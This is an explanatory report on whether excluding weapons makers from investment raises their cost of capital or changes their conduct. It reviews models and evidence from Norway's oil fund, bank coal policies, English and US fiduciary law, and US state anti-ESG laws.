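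Suppose ten equally wealthy investors own a company that they expect to be worth $100 million in a year, though it could be worth much more or less. They value it at $96 million today. If we ignore interest, the $4 million discount is their reward for taking the risk. Now suppose five of them refuse to own it. The other five must each hold twice as much, and in models of this kind the discount doubles too, so the price falls to $92 million.

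The expected return has risen from 4.2 percent to 8.7 percent, so the company must now offer 8.7 percent to anyone who buys its new shares. A new factory expected to earn 6 percent was worth building before the five left, but no longer is.

### Berk and van Binsbergen's formula

That example exaggerates the effect because the remaining investors have nothing else to sell. In a real stock market, they can pay for the weapons maker's shares by selling other shares, perhaps to the funds that are divesting. If the two sets of shares tend to rise and fall together, this swap adds little risk, and the buyers need only a small discount.

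Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate how small. Their approximation is:

Increase in the cost of capital ≈ M × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

- M is the market risk premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares compared with a safe asset. Berk and van Binsbergen use 6 percent a year.
- V is the targeted companies' share of the stock market's total value.
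- γ (gamma) is the share of investors' wealth that excludes these companies.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the targeted companies' returns and those of other shares. It is 1 if they always move together and 0 if they are unrelated.

More precisely, the result is the increase in the gap between the targeted companies' cost of capital and that of other companies.

Berk and van Binsbergen estimated the effect of shunning the American companies that FTSE, an index provider, leaves out of its FTSE4Good index for social reasons. These companies made up 27 percent of the market, and their correlation with the rest was 0.93. ESG funds held about 2 percent of the money in mutual funds. The estimated increase in the cost of capital is therefore 6% × 27% × 0.02/0.98 × (1 − 0.93²), which they report as 0.44 basis points. On $60 million of new shares, that comes to less than $2,700 a year.

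The estimated effect is most sensitive to how many investors take part. Industry groups estimate that up to 33 percent of money is invested responsibly, which would raise the effect to 10.6 basis points. Most of the increase comes from the term γ/(1 − γ), the ratio of the excluders' money to everyone else's. This ratio is 0.02 when excluders have 2 percent of the money, 1 when they have 50 percent, and 4 when they have 80 percent. In a 2025 summary, Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that excluders would need over 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect. At 80 percent, the formula gives about 88 basis points.

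### A worked example for weapons

Weapons makers account for much less than 27 percent of the market. Suppose the excluded companies make up 0.5 percent of it and their correlation with other shares is 0.7, lower than in Berk and van Binsbergen's case because arms orders depend less on the wider economy. The product of the first three terms is then 6% × 0.5% × (1 − 0.7²), or 1.53 basis points, which is multiplied by γ/(1 − γ).

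| Share of capital that excludes | γ/(1 − γ) | Increase in basis points | Extra cost per year on $1 billion of new shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.05 | 0.08 | $8,000 |
| 20 percent | 0.25 | 0.38 | $38,000 |
| 60 percent | 1.5 | 2.3 | $230,000 |

Even if excluders held 60 percent of all capital, the company would drop only projects whose expected return exceeded its original cost of capital by less than 0.023 percentage points. The effect is small because the sector is small enough for other investors to absorb easily. If excluders held 20 percent of capital, the sector would grow from 0.5 percent to about 0.63 percent of the other investors' shareholdings, which they would barely notice.

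Berk and van Binsbergen's approximation also assumes that the targeted shares are about as volatile as the market. Shares in a single industry usually fluctuate more. If they were 1.5 times as volatile as the market, every result in the table would be 2.25 times as large, and the result in the last row would be about 5 basis points.

### What the formula assumes

Berk and van Binsbergen's model covers a single period in which all investors weigh risk and return in the same way and can trade freely. Everyone who does not exclude the companies will hold them at some price. The approximation ignores small changes in how closely each company's shares follow the market, so it is less accurate when most investors exclude the companies. *The expected returns of ESG excluded stocks* (Berle, He and Ødegaard, 2022) notes that Berk and van Binsbergen accept that the effect can be large if very few investors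 are willing to own a company.

Other models predict an effect in the same direction. In Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor's *Sustainable Investing in Equilibrium* (2021), some investors enjoy owning green companies and accept lower returns from them, which shifts real investment towards those companies. Researchers disagree about whether the shift is large enough to matter.

The effect may also fade. Davies and Van Wesep (2015), in *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment*, show that if divestment depresses share prices, the investors who divest earn less than those who buy. The divesting investors' share of total wealth then shrinks, and the price recovers. At the levels in the table, the effect is too small to hurt the company or to make its remaining shareholders much richer, so the recovery would be very slow.

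A higher cost of capital does not necessarily make a company less harmful. PRI, an investor network, reports that polluting firms increased their emissions when capital became more expensive, because cleaner production needs money up front and the old methods bring in cash quickly. An arms company short of money might likewise keep selling an old weapon instead of developing a civilian product.

### When exclusion has more effect

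The formula describes shares that thousands of investors can buy. A company that needs a new loan may have only a few possible lenders, and if all of them refuse, it cannot borrow at any interest rate. In *Divesting*, Danthine and Hugard (2021) expect exclusion to have its largest effect in the market for new financing. They think young, small and local companies are the most exposed, along with those facing difficult political or technical conditions. Large, old multinationals can pay for projects from their profits or turn to investors elsewhere.

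Most weapons makers that campaigners have targeted are closer to the second group, and they sell to governments. A start-up developing a new weapon would be easier to stop, and a young AI developer that depends on outside money might be too.

Coordination matters because the last lender to refuse has much more effect than the first. Suppose a rocket start-up needs $10 million to build a factory and only five banks can lend it. If four refuse, the company still gets its loan, perhaps on worse terms, but if the fifth also refuses, it can't build the factory. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2023) describes a model by Landier and Lovo that includes a milder version of this problem. Companies in the model have to search for funders and sometimes find none, so they may limit the harm they do to keep a responsible fund willing to invest.

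### The case for staying and voting

An investor who sells shares gives up the votes that come with them. If the holders of 55 percent of a company's shares want it to stop making a weapon, and those holding a fifth of these shares sell to buyers who don't care, support falls to 44 percent.

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares with voting them in a model of polluting companies. Each company does harm worth h, which it can avoid by paying d. Investors put some weight, λ, on other people's welfare. A λ of 0.01 means they would give up $1 to bring others a benefit of $100.

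A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company votes for the clean-up if:

λ × [h − (1 − s)d] > s × d

The right-hand side is the shareholder's own loss. The left-hand side is the net benefit to everyone else, including the other shareholders' losses, multiplied by the weight the shareholder gives it. For someone who owns a tiny part of many companies, s is almost zero, so almost any concern for others is enough to satisfy the condition whenever the harm exceeds the cost.

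Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the American chemical company DuPont. In 1984 it could have spent $19 million to incinerate a toxic chemical but instead released it into the Ohio River, causing harm later estimated at $350 million. If shareholders had voted for incineration, an investor with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 in today's money would have lost about 19 cents, while the Bronfman family, which owned about 20 percent of DuPont, would have lost $3.8 million. A large shareholder may therefore be harder to persuade than many small ones.

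Selling requires more of investors. In the model, if a fraction μ of investors commit to owning only clean companies, a company's market value falls by μ times the clean-up cost d. If 20 percent divest and the clean-up costs $10 million, the company loses $2 million in value. The share of companies that clean up is always smaller than the share of investors who divest, unless everyone divests. Nobody divests unless at least one investor has a λ of at least three quarters of d/h. In DuPont's case that threshold is about 0.04, so an investor would have to be willing to give up $1 to bring others $25.

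Each divestment also makes the next one more worthwhile, so a large fund can start a chain of divestments, but only if other investors care enough to follow. Investors must then keep their promise to stay out of dirty companies. Once a company has cleaned up, they are tempted to buy those that haven't, which are more profitable. Publishing holdings, as Norway's oil fund does, makes this temptation easier to resist because anyone can check them.

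Three assumptions matter when applying these results to weapons:

- **Shareholders get a binding vote.** Edmans and colleagues noted in 2023 that no such vote on whether a company should be clean or dirty existed. Voting also fails if most shareholders care only about money, if one owner controls the votes, or if the company is private. A state-owned arms maker such as Israel's Tomer gives campaigners no vote to use.
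- **Everyone agrees on the harm.** That is plausible for a toxic chemical. A shareholder who believes that nuclear deterrence prevents wars would vote to keep building missiles out of concern for others.
- **Investors act on consequences.** Many people refuse to own weapons makers on principle, whatever effect it has. The result that nobody divests does not apply to them.

Shareholders may also influence companies by means other than voting. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) found that companies cut their carbon emissions when environmentally minded pension funds owned more of their shares, without any increase in shareholder proposals or votes against directors.

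### The case for a conditional promise

An investor can also promise to buy a company's shares if it reforms. Edmans and colleagues compare this with refusing to hold the shares whatever the company does. In their model, a large investor faces a company that wants to raise money to expand. The company's manager can reduce the harm from each unit of output, at some cost to the company's value.

Permanent exclusion keeps a company's share price low and limits its expansion, but it gives the manager no reason to reform. Edmans and colleagues liken it to a flat salary, which costs little but doesn't reward performance. A promise to buy the shares if the company reforms works like a bonus, but buying them helps the company grow even though it still does some harm.

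For example, suppose an excluded company does 100 units of harm, and would grow by 20 percent if the investor bought its shares. If reform halves the harm per unit of output, total harm falls to 60, so the promise is better than exclusion. If reform cuts harm per unit by only 10 percent, total harm rises to 108, and exclusion is better. The two are equal when reform cuts harm per unit by one sixth.

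Edmans and colleagues suggest that exclusion may suit controversial weapons because it is hard to make them less harmful. That is reasonable for a company that only makes cluster rockets and offers to fit a better fuze, but less convincing for one like Textron, which could stop making its bomb and go on selling aircraft. The model's "exclusion" is also stricter than most campaigners' demands. PAX takes companies off its list when they end production, and the oil fund has readmitted some companies, so both already make something close to a conditional promise.

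An investor's promise to buy a company's shares if it reforms has to be credible. An investor who cares only about harm has no reason to buy the shares after the reform, since buying would help the company expand. The manager can foresee this and will not reform. The promise is more believable if the investor also wants profits. In a later version of the paper, Edmans and colleagues assume that investors cannot commit to future trades, and find that reform happens only when the investor's social concern is moderate. An index provider can avoid the problem by publishing a rule for readmitting companies, because funds that track the index must buy a company's shares when it is readmitted.

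The model also depends on investors being able to see whether the company has reformed. The less reliable the signs of reform are, the larger the reward has to be, and the secrecy common in the arms industry makes those signs less reliable. Profit-seeking traders weaken both strategies, but exclusion more, because they buy the cheap shares that the excluder avoids.

### Stigma

None of these formulas includes stigma, which can hurt a company through customers, staff and legislators even if its share price does not move.

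Broccardo and colleagues' main model favors voting over divestment, but they say its biggest limitation is that it treats people's social preferences as fixed. They think divestment is better at changing people's minds. The press covers a shareholder vote at most twice, when it is announced and when the votes are counted, but a divestment campaign makes news each time a famous institution joins. A determined minority can therefore achieve things through divestment that it could never win in a vote.

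Staff and legislators probably matter more to weapons makers than customers do, since governments buy the weapons and few of them respond to boycotts. Broccardo and colleagues expect refusals by highly qualified workers to be particularly effective, because such workers are hard to replace. Paying 200 specialist engineers an extra $10,000 a year each would cost an arms company $2 million a year, almost nine times the $230,000 in the last row of the table, where investors holding 60 percent of the world's capital shun the company. Legislators can do even more damage. Textron blamed the political environment for its difficulty in selling cluster bombs abroad.

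Danthine and Hugard point out that companies can dilute the stigma or improve their image without changing what they do, so the outcome is uncertain. The campaigns that attract the most attention also may not have the best causes. Broccardo and colleagues therefore still consider voting the better guide to what benefits society, but this depends on shareholders having a vote and agreeing about the harm.

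## Measured effects on share prices, borrowing and conduct

Economic models predict that exclusion lowers a company's share price, if only slightly, and raises its cost of capital. Norway's oil fund offers the best test because it published the date of each exclusion and usually sold its shares beforehand. Researchers who studied those shares disagree about whether the price falls lasted. The evidence on bank loans is stronger, but most of it concerns the coal industry.

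### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's actual return around an announcement with the return expected without it. Researchers estimate how the share normally moves with the market. Suppose a missile maker's shares usually move 1.2 percent when the market moves 1 percent. On the day Norway announces the exclusion, the market falls 1 percent and the missile maker's shares fall 2.2 percent. The market accounts for 1.2 points of that fall, and the remaining 1 point is the abnormal return. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days and average them across many companies, so that unrelated news about any one company mostly cancels out.

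A company's share price should fall and stay down if exclusion permanently raises its cost of capital, but it should recover if some investors sell and others soon buy the cheaper shares.

### Share prices after Norway's exclusions

Atta-Darkua (2017), in *Corporate Ethical Behaviours and Equity Value*, studied 116 exclusions between 2005 and mid-2016. From two trading days before the announcement to the day itself, the companies lost 1.1 percent of their value, or $65 million on average. Five days after the announcement, the loss was 1.75 percent, or $185 million. By the tenth day it had shrunk to about 0.5 percent, too little to distinguish from zero. The study's test statistics imply a margin of error of about 1.3 points on that last figure, so a lasting fall of 1 percent would also fit the data.

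Among 53 companies with ownership data, pension funds and endowments cut their holdings by about 21 percent over the following year, while institutions as a whole cut theirs by 1.2 percent. Index funds and funds that seek high dividends increased their holdings more than other funds. Atta-Darkua concludes that investors who don't care about ethics bought the shares and pushed the price back up.

The companies' shares fell about as much when the oil fund had owned none of them as when it had owned some. They also fell in ten cases where the fund published a recommendation to exclude a company but did not follow it. Investors therefore seem to have reacted more to the published criticism than to the loss of one shareholder.

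Al Ayoubi and Enjolras (2021) studied 149 exclusions between 2006 and 2018 in *How Norway's sovereign wealth fund negative screening affects firms' value and behaviour*. They also found a significant fall, but describe it as permanent for "norm-based" exclusions, which usually means those made for violating international norms.

Berle and colleagues followed prices for longer, from 20 trading days before the announcement to 40 after it. Prices rose by about 1.5 percent in the month before the announcement, when the fund was normally selling. They dipped briefly at the announcement and then rose again.

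| Study | Exclusions | Weapons producers | First price change | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atta-Darkua | 116 | 20 (14 nuclear, 6 cluster) | Down 1.1 percent | Mostly reversed in two weeks |
| Al Ayoubi and Enjolras | 149 | Probably no more than 26 | Down 1.0 percent | Lasting fall for norm-based cases |
| Berle and colleagues | 189 | 26 | Brief dip | Up about 2 percent after 40 trading days |

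The figure of 26 for Al Ayoubi and Enjolras is an upper estimate based on Berle and colleagues' count of weapons exclusions over a longer period.

The studies' results differ partly because they cover different lengths of time. According to Berle and colleagues, the earlier studies covered only a few days around the announcement. Atta-Darkua's average was near its lowest on the fifth day, so a study that ended then would have missed the later recovery.

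Of the 116 exclusions Atta-Darkua studied, 44 were of coal companies, which the fund announced in April 2016. Any other news about coal that week would have affected all 44 companies, so they provide much less evidence than 44 separate announcements. When Atta-Darkua used a method that gives such clusters less weight, the fall in share prices was significant only up to the day of the announcement.

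The rise that Berle and colleagues found doesn't show that exclusion helps a company. Over three months, small errors in the expected return add up and other news moves the share price. These companies also tended to beat the market model anyway. A company that beats it by 5 percent a year would beat it by more than 1 percent over the 60 trading days even if Norway had not excluded it.

### Why high returns are ambiguous

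Berle and colleagues also constructed a portfolio that held each company from the month after its exclusion until the fund revoked the exclusion. Between 2005 and 2021, the portfolio earned about 5 percent a year more than a standard model predicted from its exposure to the market and to factors such as company size. The excess return was 8.5 percent for companies excluded over their conduct and 3.4 percent for those excluded over their products. The 3.4 percent estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Weapons makers account for only 26 of the 122 product-based exclusions, while coal accounts for 75.

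High returns could mean that exclusion raised the companies' cost of capital, or that the companies did better than investors expected. Suppose investors expect an arms company to pay them $8 a year forever. If they want a return of 8 percent, they will pay $100 for the company. If exclusion makes them want 13 percent, they will pay only about $62, and anyone who buys at that price can expect to earn 13 percent a year. But if the price stays at $100 and an unexpected contract lifts one year's return to 13 percent, investors earn the same high return that year without any increase in the cost of capital.

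Only the first case begins with a price fall of 38 percent. None of the event studies found a fall close to that, so Norway's announcements cannot have raised the cost of capital by 5 points. In their published article, *The stock market and corporate consequences of the ethical exclusions* (2025), Berle and colleagues report no evidence of a causal link. They suggest that investors already knew about the companies' activities and had taken them into account. The companies had earned similar excess returns in the two years before exclusion, although that estimate was not statistically significant. This finding fits both explanations, since the companies could have been out of favour, or lucky, before Norway acted.

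Good luck is an especially plausible explanation for arms makers' excess return. The 5 percent figure predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it leaves out the surge in defence shares that followed. Including those years would probably raise the excess return, but it would not show that exclusion had made the companies' capital more expensive. A company whose share price doubles can raise the same amount of money by selling half as many new shares.

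Event studies can rule out a large effect on share prices, but not one as small as the economic models predict. An increase of 0.44 basis points in the cost of capital, one of Berk and van Binsbergen's estimates, would lower the $100 price in the example by about five cents.

Companies that the fund later readmitted earned an excess return of 5.6 percent a year while excluded and close to zero afterwards. Berle and colleagues interpret this drop as a fall in the companies' cost of capital. But the later estimate has a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points either way, so the true return after readmission could easily have been 5 percent too. A large fall in the cost of capital should also make a company's share price jump when the fund readmits it, but Atta-Darkua found no significant rise in nine such cases.

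Hoepner and Schopohl (2018), whose work Berle and colleagues discuss, studied companies excluded by Norway's oil fund and Sweden's national pension funds. They found no significant difference between the excluded companies' returns and the funds' benchmarks. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 5 percent, because their period was shorter and estimating average returns precisely requires many years of data. Excluding shares with high returns also need not cost a fund much. If the excluded companies made up 1 percent of its index and beat the rest by 4 percentage points a year, the fund would lose 0.04 percentage points a year, the same as Norges Bank's estimate for its product-based exclusions.

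### When many investors sell

Norway's fund typically owns about 1.5 percent of a company, so its sales alone may be too small to matter. In *The effect of Divestment from ESG Exchange Traded Funds*, Gehricke, Aschakulporn and colleagues examined 45,397 sales between 2013 and 2022 by 176 funds, most of which follow an index. The companies' shares did worse after the sales, and the loss did not reverse within five quarters. It was larger when more funds sold in the same quarter. The companies' cost of capital also rose after coordinated selling, and the cost of debt rose last.

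This is some of the best evidence that coordination matters, but it is less clear that the sales caused the losses. An index may drop a company after a scandal or because its business is shrinking, and either could also explain poor returns over the next year. Norway's exclusions are less affected by this problem because the Council on Ethics doesn't choose companies for their financial performance. The 45,397 sales also cover all kinds of companies, of which weapons makers are probably a small minority.

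The campaign against companies doing business in apartheid South Africa is the usual historical comparison. It was popular and many institutions sold their shares, yet Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found no evidence that it reduced the companies' market value. Gehricke and colleagues explain that the shares mainly passed to less concerned investors. The result is discouraging for campaigners who hope to hurt arms makers through their share prices, but it does not show that the boycott failed politically.

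### Bank loans are harder to replace

Debt may be a more promising target than equity. Gehricke and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Eccles and colleagues that compared alcohol, tobacco, gambling, weapons and fossil fuel companies with other companies. It found no significant difference in the cost of new equity, but companies in those five industries paid significantly more for new debt. The comparison doesn't isolate weapons makers or show that ethical exclusion caused the difference.

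Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, provide stronger evidence, from the coal industry. They identified 82 banks with policies restricting coal finance. Because many policies had exceptions, they scored each from 0 to 1 by the share of a standard list of coal deals it prohibited. The policy of Japan's MUFG scored 0.14 because it banned little beyond new coal plants and one kind of mining. Barclays' policy, which also phased out general lending to companies that depend on coal, scored 0.93.

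They then calculated each coal company's exposure from the banks it had used between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed. For example, a company that had raised 60 percent of its debt through a bank whose policy later scored 0.5, and the rest through banks that adopted none, would have an exposure of 0.3. Comparing each company with others of similar size and others in the same country in the same year helps rule out other explanations, such as a new national climate law.

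Green and Vallee report their results for an increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies differ:

- **Borrowing:** companies issued about 20 percent less debt a year. They did not significantly increase their borrowing from banks without coal policies, or sell more shares to make up the difference.
- **Plant closures:** after 2015, a coal plant was 41 percent more likely to close in a given year. If 20 plants in every 1,000 would otherwise have closed, about 28 did.

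Exposure did not predict closures before 2015, which makes it less likely that the strictest banks simply had clients with older plants. The working paper estimated that the policies prevented one gigaton of greenhouse gas emissions, and the published version lowered the estimate to 0.62 gigaton.

The fall in borrowing was concentrated among mining companies, so it does not readily explain why power plants closed. Green and Vallee suggest that electricity companies could still borrow to build other kinds of plants, which the bank policies often allow. If so, the policies may have led owners to close coal plants by steering new loans to other kinds of plants, rather than by leaving the owners short of money.

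Lenders are harder to replace than shareholders because a bank learns about a borrower over many years. A new bank has to build that knowledge again and may wonder why the old one left. Lending for large projects also tends to be regional, which limits the choice of banks.

However, bank policies do not always work. *Can Banks Save Mountains?* (Haushalter, Henry and Iliev, 2023) found that earlier policies against mountaintop removal, a destructive form of coal mining, did not meaningfully change lending or mining on average. Large banks, banks under media pressure and banks operating in the affected states were more likely to cut their lending. Another study that Green and Vallee cite examined Operation Choke Point, a US Department of Justice programme that led a small group of banks to drop certain borrowers. Because so few banks were involved, those borrowers fully replaced the lost loans.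 By contrast, the banks that adopted coal policies had previously provided 60 percent of the coal industry's debt.

Green and Vallee chose coal because they expected bank policies to have the most effect there. Coal companies need a lot of money up front and borrow much of it through banks. Large arms makers can often rely on profits and government payments instead.

### What companies did after exclusion

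Between 2005 and 2021 the oil fund revoked 26 of its 189 exclusions, or 14 percent, according to Berle and colleagues. Their 2025 article gives the reasons, in categories that add up to 28:

| Reason for revocation | Number |
|---|---|
| Company changed its products | 11 |
| Company ended the activity | 7 |
| Company sold a subsidiary | 4 |
| Other | 6 |

A sale may leave the harmful activity unchanged under a new owner. The fund excluded Dongfeng Motor of China for supplying military equipment to Myanmar, then readmitted it after sanctions on the country ended, although the company had taken no action itself.

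Weapons makers left the list more often than the 14 percent average. Berle and colleagues name five companies that the fund readmitted after they ended their involvement in cluster munitions (General Dynamics, Hanwha, L3, Raytheon and Thales) and five that it readmitted after they ended their involvement in nuclear weapons (AECOM, BAE Systems, Finmeccanica, Serco and United Technologies). If all ten fall within the study's period, that is more than a third of the 26 weapons exclusions. But the fund later excluded BAE Systems, General Dynamics and L3's successor, L3Harris, for nuclear weapons work. Readmission also does not show that investors caused a company to change.

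Companies with fast-growing revenue probably needed new capital, and so had more reason to seek readmission. They were somewhat more likely to have their exclusion revoked, although the evidence is weak. Of the readmitted companies, 58 percent later raised new equity, compared with 37 percent of those still excluded. The readmitted companies may have changed to raise money more cheaply, or they may have been growing businesses that were changing their products anyway.

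Chowdhury, Otchere and Uddin argue in *Are exclusions by large public investors effective* that exclusion changes many more companies than the number of revocations suggests. They examined 156 companies that the oil fund excluded between 2000 and 2019. After exclusion, the companies' carbon emissions, as measured in the study, fell and their scores for environmental and social conduct improved. The changes were larger after 2015 and in countries where people are more aware of climate risks.

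Emissions are the wrong outcome to measure for weapons, because a missile maker can cut its emissions and still build as many missiles as before. The companies also increased their capital and research spending, which a higher cost of capital should have discouraged. If exclusion did change their behaviour, it probably did so by affecting their reputations.

### What remains untested for weapons makers

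No study appears to have measured the effect of exclusion on weapons makers separately, and the small number of cases would make this difficult. Atta-Darkua's estimate of the initial price fall, based on all 116 companies, had a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. The margin would be about 1.8 points for the 20 weapons makers alone, so a fall of 1.1 percent could easily be due to chance.

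Nobody seems to have applied Green and Vallee's method to arms companies. Researchers would need to know when each bank adopted its weapons policy, what the policy prohibited and which producers the bank had lent to beforehand. PAX's reports contain some of this information. The best outcome to measure would be the number of weapons produced, but governments and companies often keep that secret.

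Researchers could also test whether bank exclusions made borrowing more expensive for nuclear weapons companies by checking whether their borrowing costs fell relative to similar companies' after banks such as SEB relaxed their policies in 2025. Rising defence budgets would also make lenders more willing. To help separate the two effects, researchers could compare companies that had relied on those banks with companies that had borrowed elsewhere, because higher defence budgets should benefit both groups.

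## Fiduciary duty and laws against ethical exclusion

Pension trustees owe their fund's members a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the members' interests, which courts usually take to mean financial interests. This limits trustees' freedom to exclude weapons makers on ethical grounds. English law leaves some room for ethics, while US law on private pensions leaves much less. Several American states also penalise financial firms that refuse to deal with certain industries.

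### The English test

The leading English case is Cowan v Scargill. Five trustees whom the mineworkers' union had appointed to the coal industry's pension fund wanted it to stop investing abroad and in oil and gas, which competed with coal. In 1984 the High Court ruled against them because trustees must normally set aside their own politics and seek the best return for members. The judge, Robert Megarry, allowed for a rare exception. If all the beneficiaries were adults who condemned armaments, for example, earning more money from arms might not benefit them.

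A second case, Harries v Church Commissioners, concerned a charity. In 1991 the court accepted the Church of England commissioners' policy of avoiding arms makers and some other industries, since plenty of other investments remained. But it refused the Bishop of Oxford's request to make them go further.

*Fiduciary duties of investment intermediaries*, a 2014 review by the Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, turned such rulings into a two-part test. Trustees may act on an ethical concern if they have good reason to think that members share it and if doing so does not risk significant financial detriment to the fund. The test does not apply to trustees who sell a producer's shares because they expect it to lose orders, since that is a financial judgement.

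Suppose a £1 billion fund has £200,000 in a company that makes cluster rockets. If the trustees sell the shares and the price then doubles, the fund misses a gain of only 0.02 percent of its value. The United Kingdom has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which gives the trustees some reason to think that members would object to the weapon. Excluding this company probably passes the test.

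Excluding the whole defence industry is harder to justify. IPE reports that the Danish pension fund PFA readmitted large European arms companies in 2022, and that its defence investments returned 371 percent over the next 34 months, compared with 38 percent for a world index. A £1 billion fund that had moved £10 million from defence into the index at the start would have ended up about £33 million worse off, or 3.3 percent of its original value. Trustees could not have known this in advance, and the test concerns the risk at the time of the decision. Members are also more likely to disagree about excluding makers of fighter jets than makers of cluster bombs.

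The government has tried to narrow this freedom for council pension funds. It issued guidance telling them not to use their investments to boycott foreign countries or the British defence industry. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled by three to two that ministers had no power to issue that instruction, but Parliament gave them that power in 2022.

### Waltham Forest leaves defence

In 2024 the pension fund of Waltham Forest, a London borough, pledged to divest from the arms trade. Waltham Forest Council's *Pension Committee moving forward with divestment from arms trade* describes the fund, which has about 35,000 members, as the first in British local government to make such a pledge. On 25 March 2026 the fund confirmed that it could divest without material harm to its finances. The councillors on its committee are not legally trustees but have a similar role, according to the committee's terms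 of reference in Open Council Network's *Pension Committee*.

The fund's advisers assessed the financial effect, but the fund has not published their work, so outsiders cannot check it. Their conclusion is plausible. When the council first announced the policy, it said only a small portion of the fund was in companies involved in producing arms, and none was in companies whose main source of income was arms, according to the BBC's *Council pulls funds from firms linked to arms trade*.

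There is less evidence about members' views. IPE reports that the fund did not have to canvass its members because the financial effect was insignificant. But a small cost satisfies only one of the two conditions in the Law Commission's test. The committee also needed reason to think that members agreed. The test does not require a survey, and the committee may have had other grounds, but the council's announcement says only that members expect responsible investment.

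Which companies the fund excludes depends on how it defines the arms trade. In November 2024 the council adopted a definition covering companies that sell "controversial weapons", including chemical, biological and incendiary ones, according to the Waltham Forest Echo's *Slow progress on pension fund arms divestment frustrating, councillors say* (2025). IPE instead describes a threshold of 5 percent of revenue from arms, taken from the rules for S&P's climate indices. That threshold would exclude many makers of ordinary military equipment but probably miss most producers of banned weapons.

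The March decision did not itself involve selling any shares. Waltham Forest invests through London CIV, a company that pools London councils' pension money, and will move its money once London CIV offers suitable funds. In late 2025, London CIV was still checking that the proposed exclusions would not compromise its own fiduciary duties (London CIV, 2025). *Council to move ahead with divesting pension funds from arms trade* (Mann, 2026) reports that the council had aimed to finish by March 2026 and that activists remained worried about the pace.

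Another council fund, the Avon Pension Fund in southwest England, reached the opposite decision. After the fund received petitions to divest from companies supplying Israel, its committee voted 8 to 2 to stay invested in aerospace and defence, according to IPE. The two decisions are legally compatible because the English test permits but does not require trustees to exclude companies on ethical grounds.

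### Private pensions in the United States

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private workplace pensions in the United States. It requires those who run a plan to act prudently and solely in the interest of its members, for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying reasonable costs. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled in Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer that "benefits" here means financial benefits. Trustees of these plans therefore cannot rely on Megarry's exception, even if every member would accept lower returns to avoid profiting from cluster bombs.

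Some of this strictness has a practical reason. English council pensions follow a formula, so if an exclusion loses money, employers and ultimately local taxpayers make up most of the shortfall. In the common American 401(k) plan, each worker has an individual account, so a loss reduces that worker's pension.

*Spence v. American Airlines* (Martin, Amert and colleagues, 2026) describes the first case to test these duties against ESG investing in any depth. Employees sued American Airlines for leaving the votes on their retirement plans' shares to BlackRock, an investment manager that used them to support environmental and social causes. In January 2025, Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas found that the airline had breached its duty of loyalty by letting its own corporate interests influence the plans. He found no breach of its duty of prudence, because it had followed normal industry practice.

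The employees won no damages because, according to Ropes & Gray's *Final Judgment in Spence v. American Airlines* (2025), O'Connor ruled in September 2025 that they had not proved that the breach had caused any loss. He imposed a permanent injunction, which bars the plans from voting shares for non-financial reasons and requires at least two independent members on the benefits committee for five years. In February 2026 he refused to reconsider, though he let the airline comply partly by collecting yearly certificates from its investment managers. He also awarded the employees' lawyers about $4.6 million.

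The ruling poses a problem for the view that shareholders should stay invested and vote instead of selling. O'Connor faulted the airline for failing to question how its manager used the votes, not for excluding companies. A private American plan would need a financial reason to vote against making a weapon, just as it would to sell the shares. But this is one district judge's view, and other courts may disagree.

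### State laws against exclusion

About 18 states have passed laws to discourage ESG considerations, according to Davis Polk's *Survey of state law restrictions on ESG*. Some tell public pension funds to consider only financial factors, much as ERISA does for private ones. Others penalise banks and asset managers for refusing to deal with particular industries, in three main ways:

- **Blacklists.** Officials list financial firms that "boycott" an industry, and state funds must sell their investments in those firms.
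- **Contract bans.** A company has to certify that it does not boycott the industry before a public body may hire it.
- **Fair access laws.** Banks may not refuse customers for certain reasons, whether or not the bank does any business with the state.

Blacklists and contract bans apply to a firm's policies as a whole, so a bank can lose a contract to sell a school district's bonds because of a lending policy unrelated to the district.

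| State | Method | Industries it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Blacklist, contract bans | Fossil fuels, firearms, ammunition |
| Kentucky | Blacklist, contract ban | Fossil fuels |
| Arkansas | Blacklist, contract ban | Fossil fuels, agriculture, firearms, and companies rejected on non-financial grounds |
| Louisiana | Contract ban | Firearms |
| Georgia | Fair access | Firearms |
| Idaho | Contract and deposit bans, fair access | Mainly fossil fuels, timber, minerals, nuclear power, agriculture, firearms |
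| Florida | Deposit ban, fair access | Any industry |

None of these laws specifically protects makers of military weapons or technology companies, but Florida's is broad enough to protect both, since it forbids banks to turn customers away because of their industry. A bank could still refuse a cluster munitions maker or an AI developer as a bad credit risk, but it would find it hard to defend a published ethical exclusion as a judgement about risk.

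Texas's *S.B. No. 19* defines a firearm as a weapon that "expels a projectile by the action of explosive or expanding gases". Read literally, that covers artillery guns as well as hunting rifles, so a company that makes both rifle ammunition and cluster shells is a "firearm entity". But a bank breaks the rule only if it refuses a company "based solely on its status" as one. A bank therefore seems to be safe if it rejects the company for its cluster shells, but runs more legal risk if it rejects every arms maker.

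### The Texas fossil fuel law in court

Texas's other 2021 law, SB 13, protects fossil fuel companies. The state comptroller, Texas's chief financial officer, lists firms that boycott them. If a listed firm doesn't stop within 90 days, state funds generally have to sell their holdings in it, according to Fenwick's *Strike Two*. To win public contracts worth more than $100,000, companies with at least ten employees must also promise not to boycott the industry.

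The first list, in August 2022, had ten firms and 348 investment funds, according to S&P Global. BlackRock was one of the firms. Texas later withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock's management, according to ImpactAlpha's *Texas boots BlackRock, saddling Texans with the costs of its campaign*.

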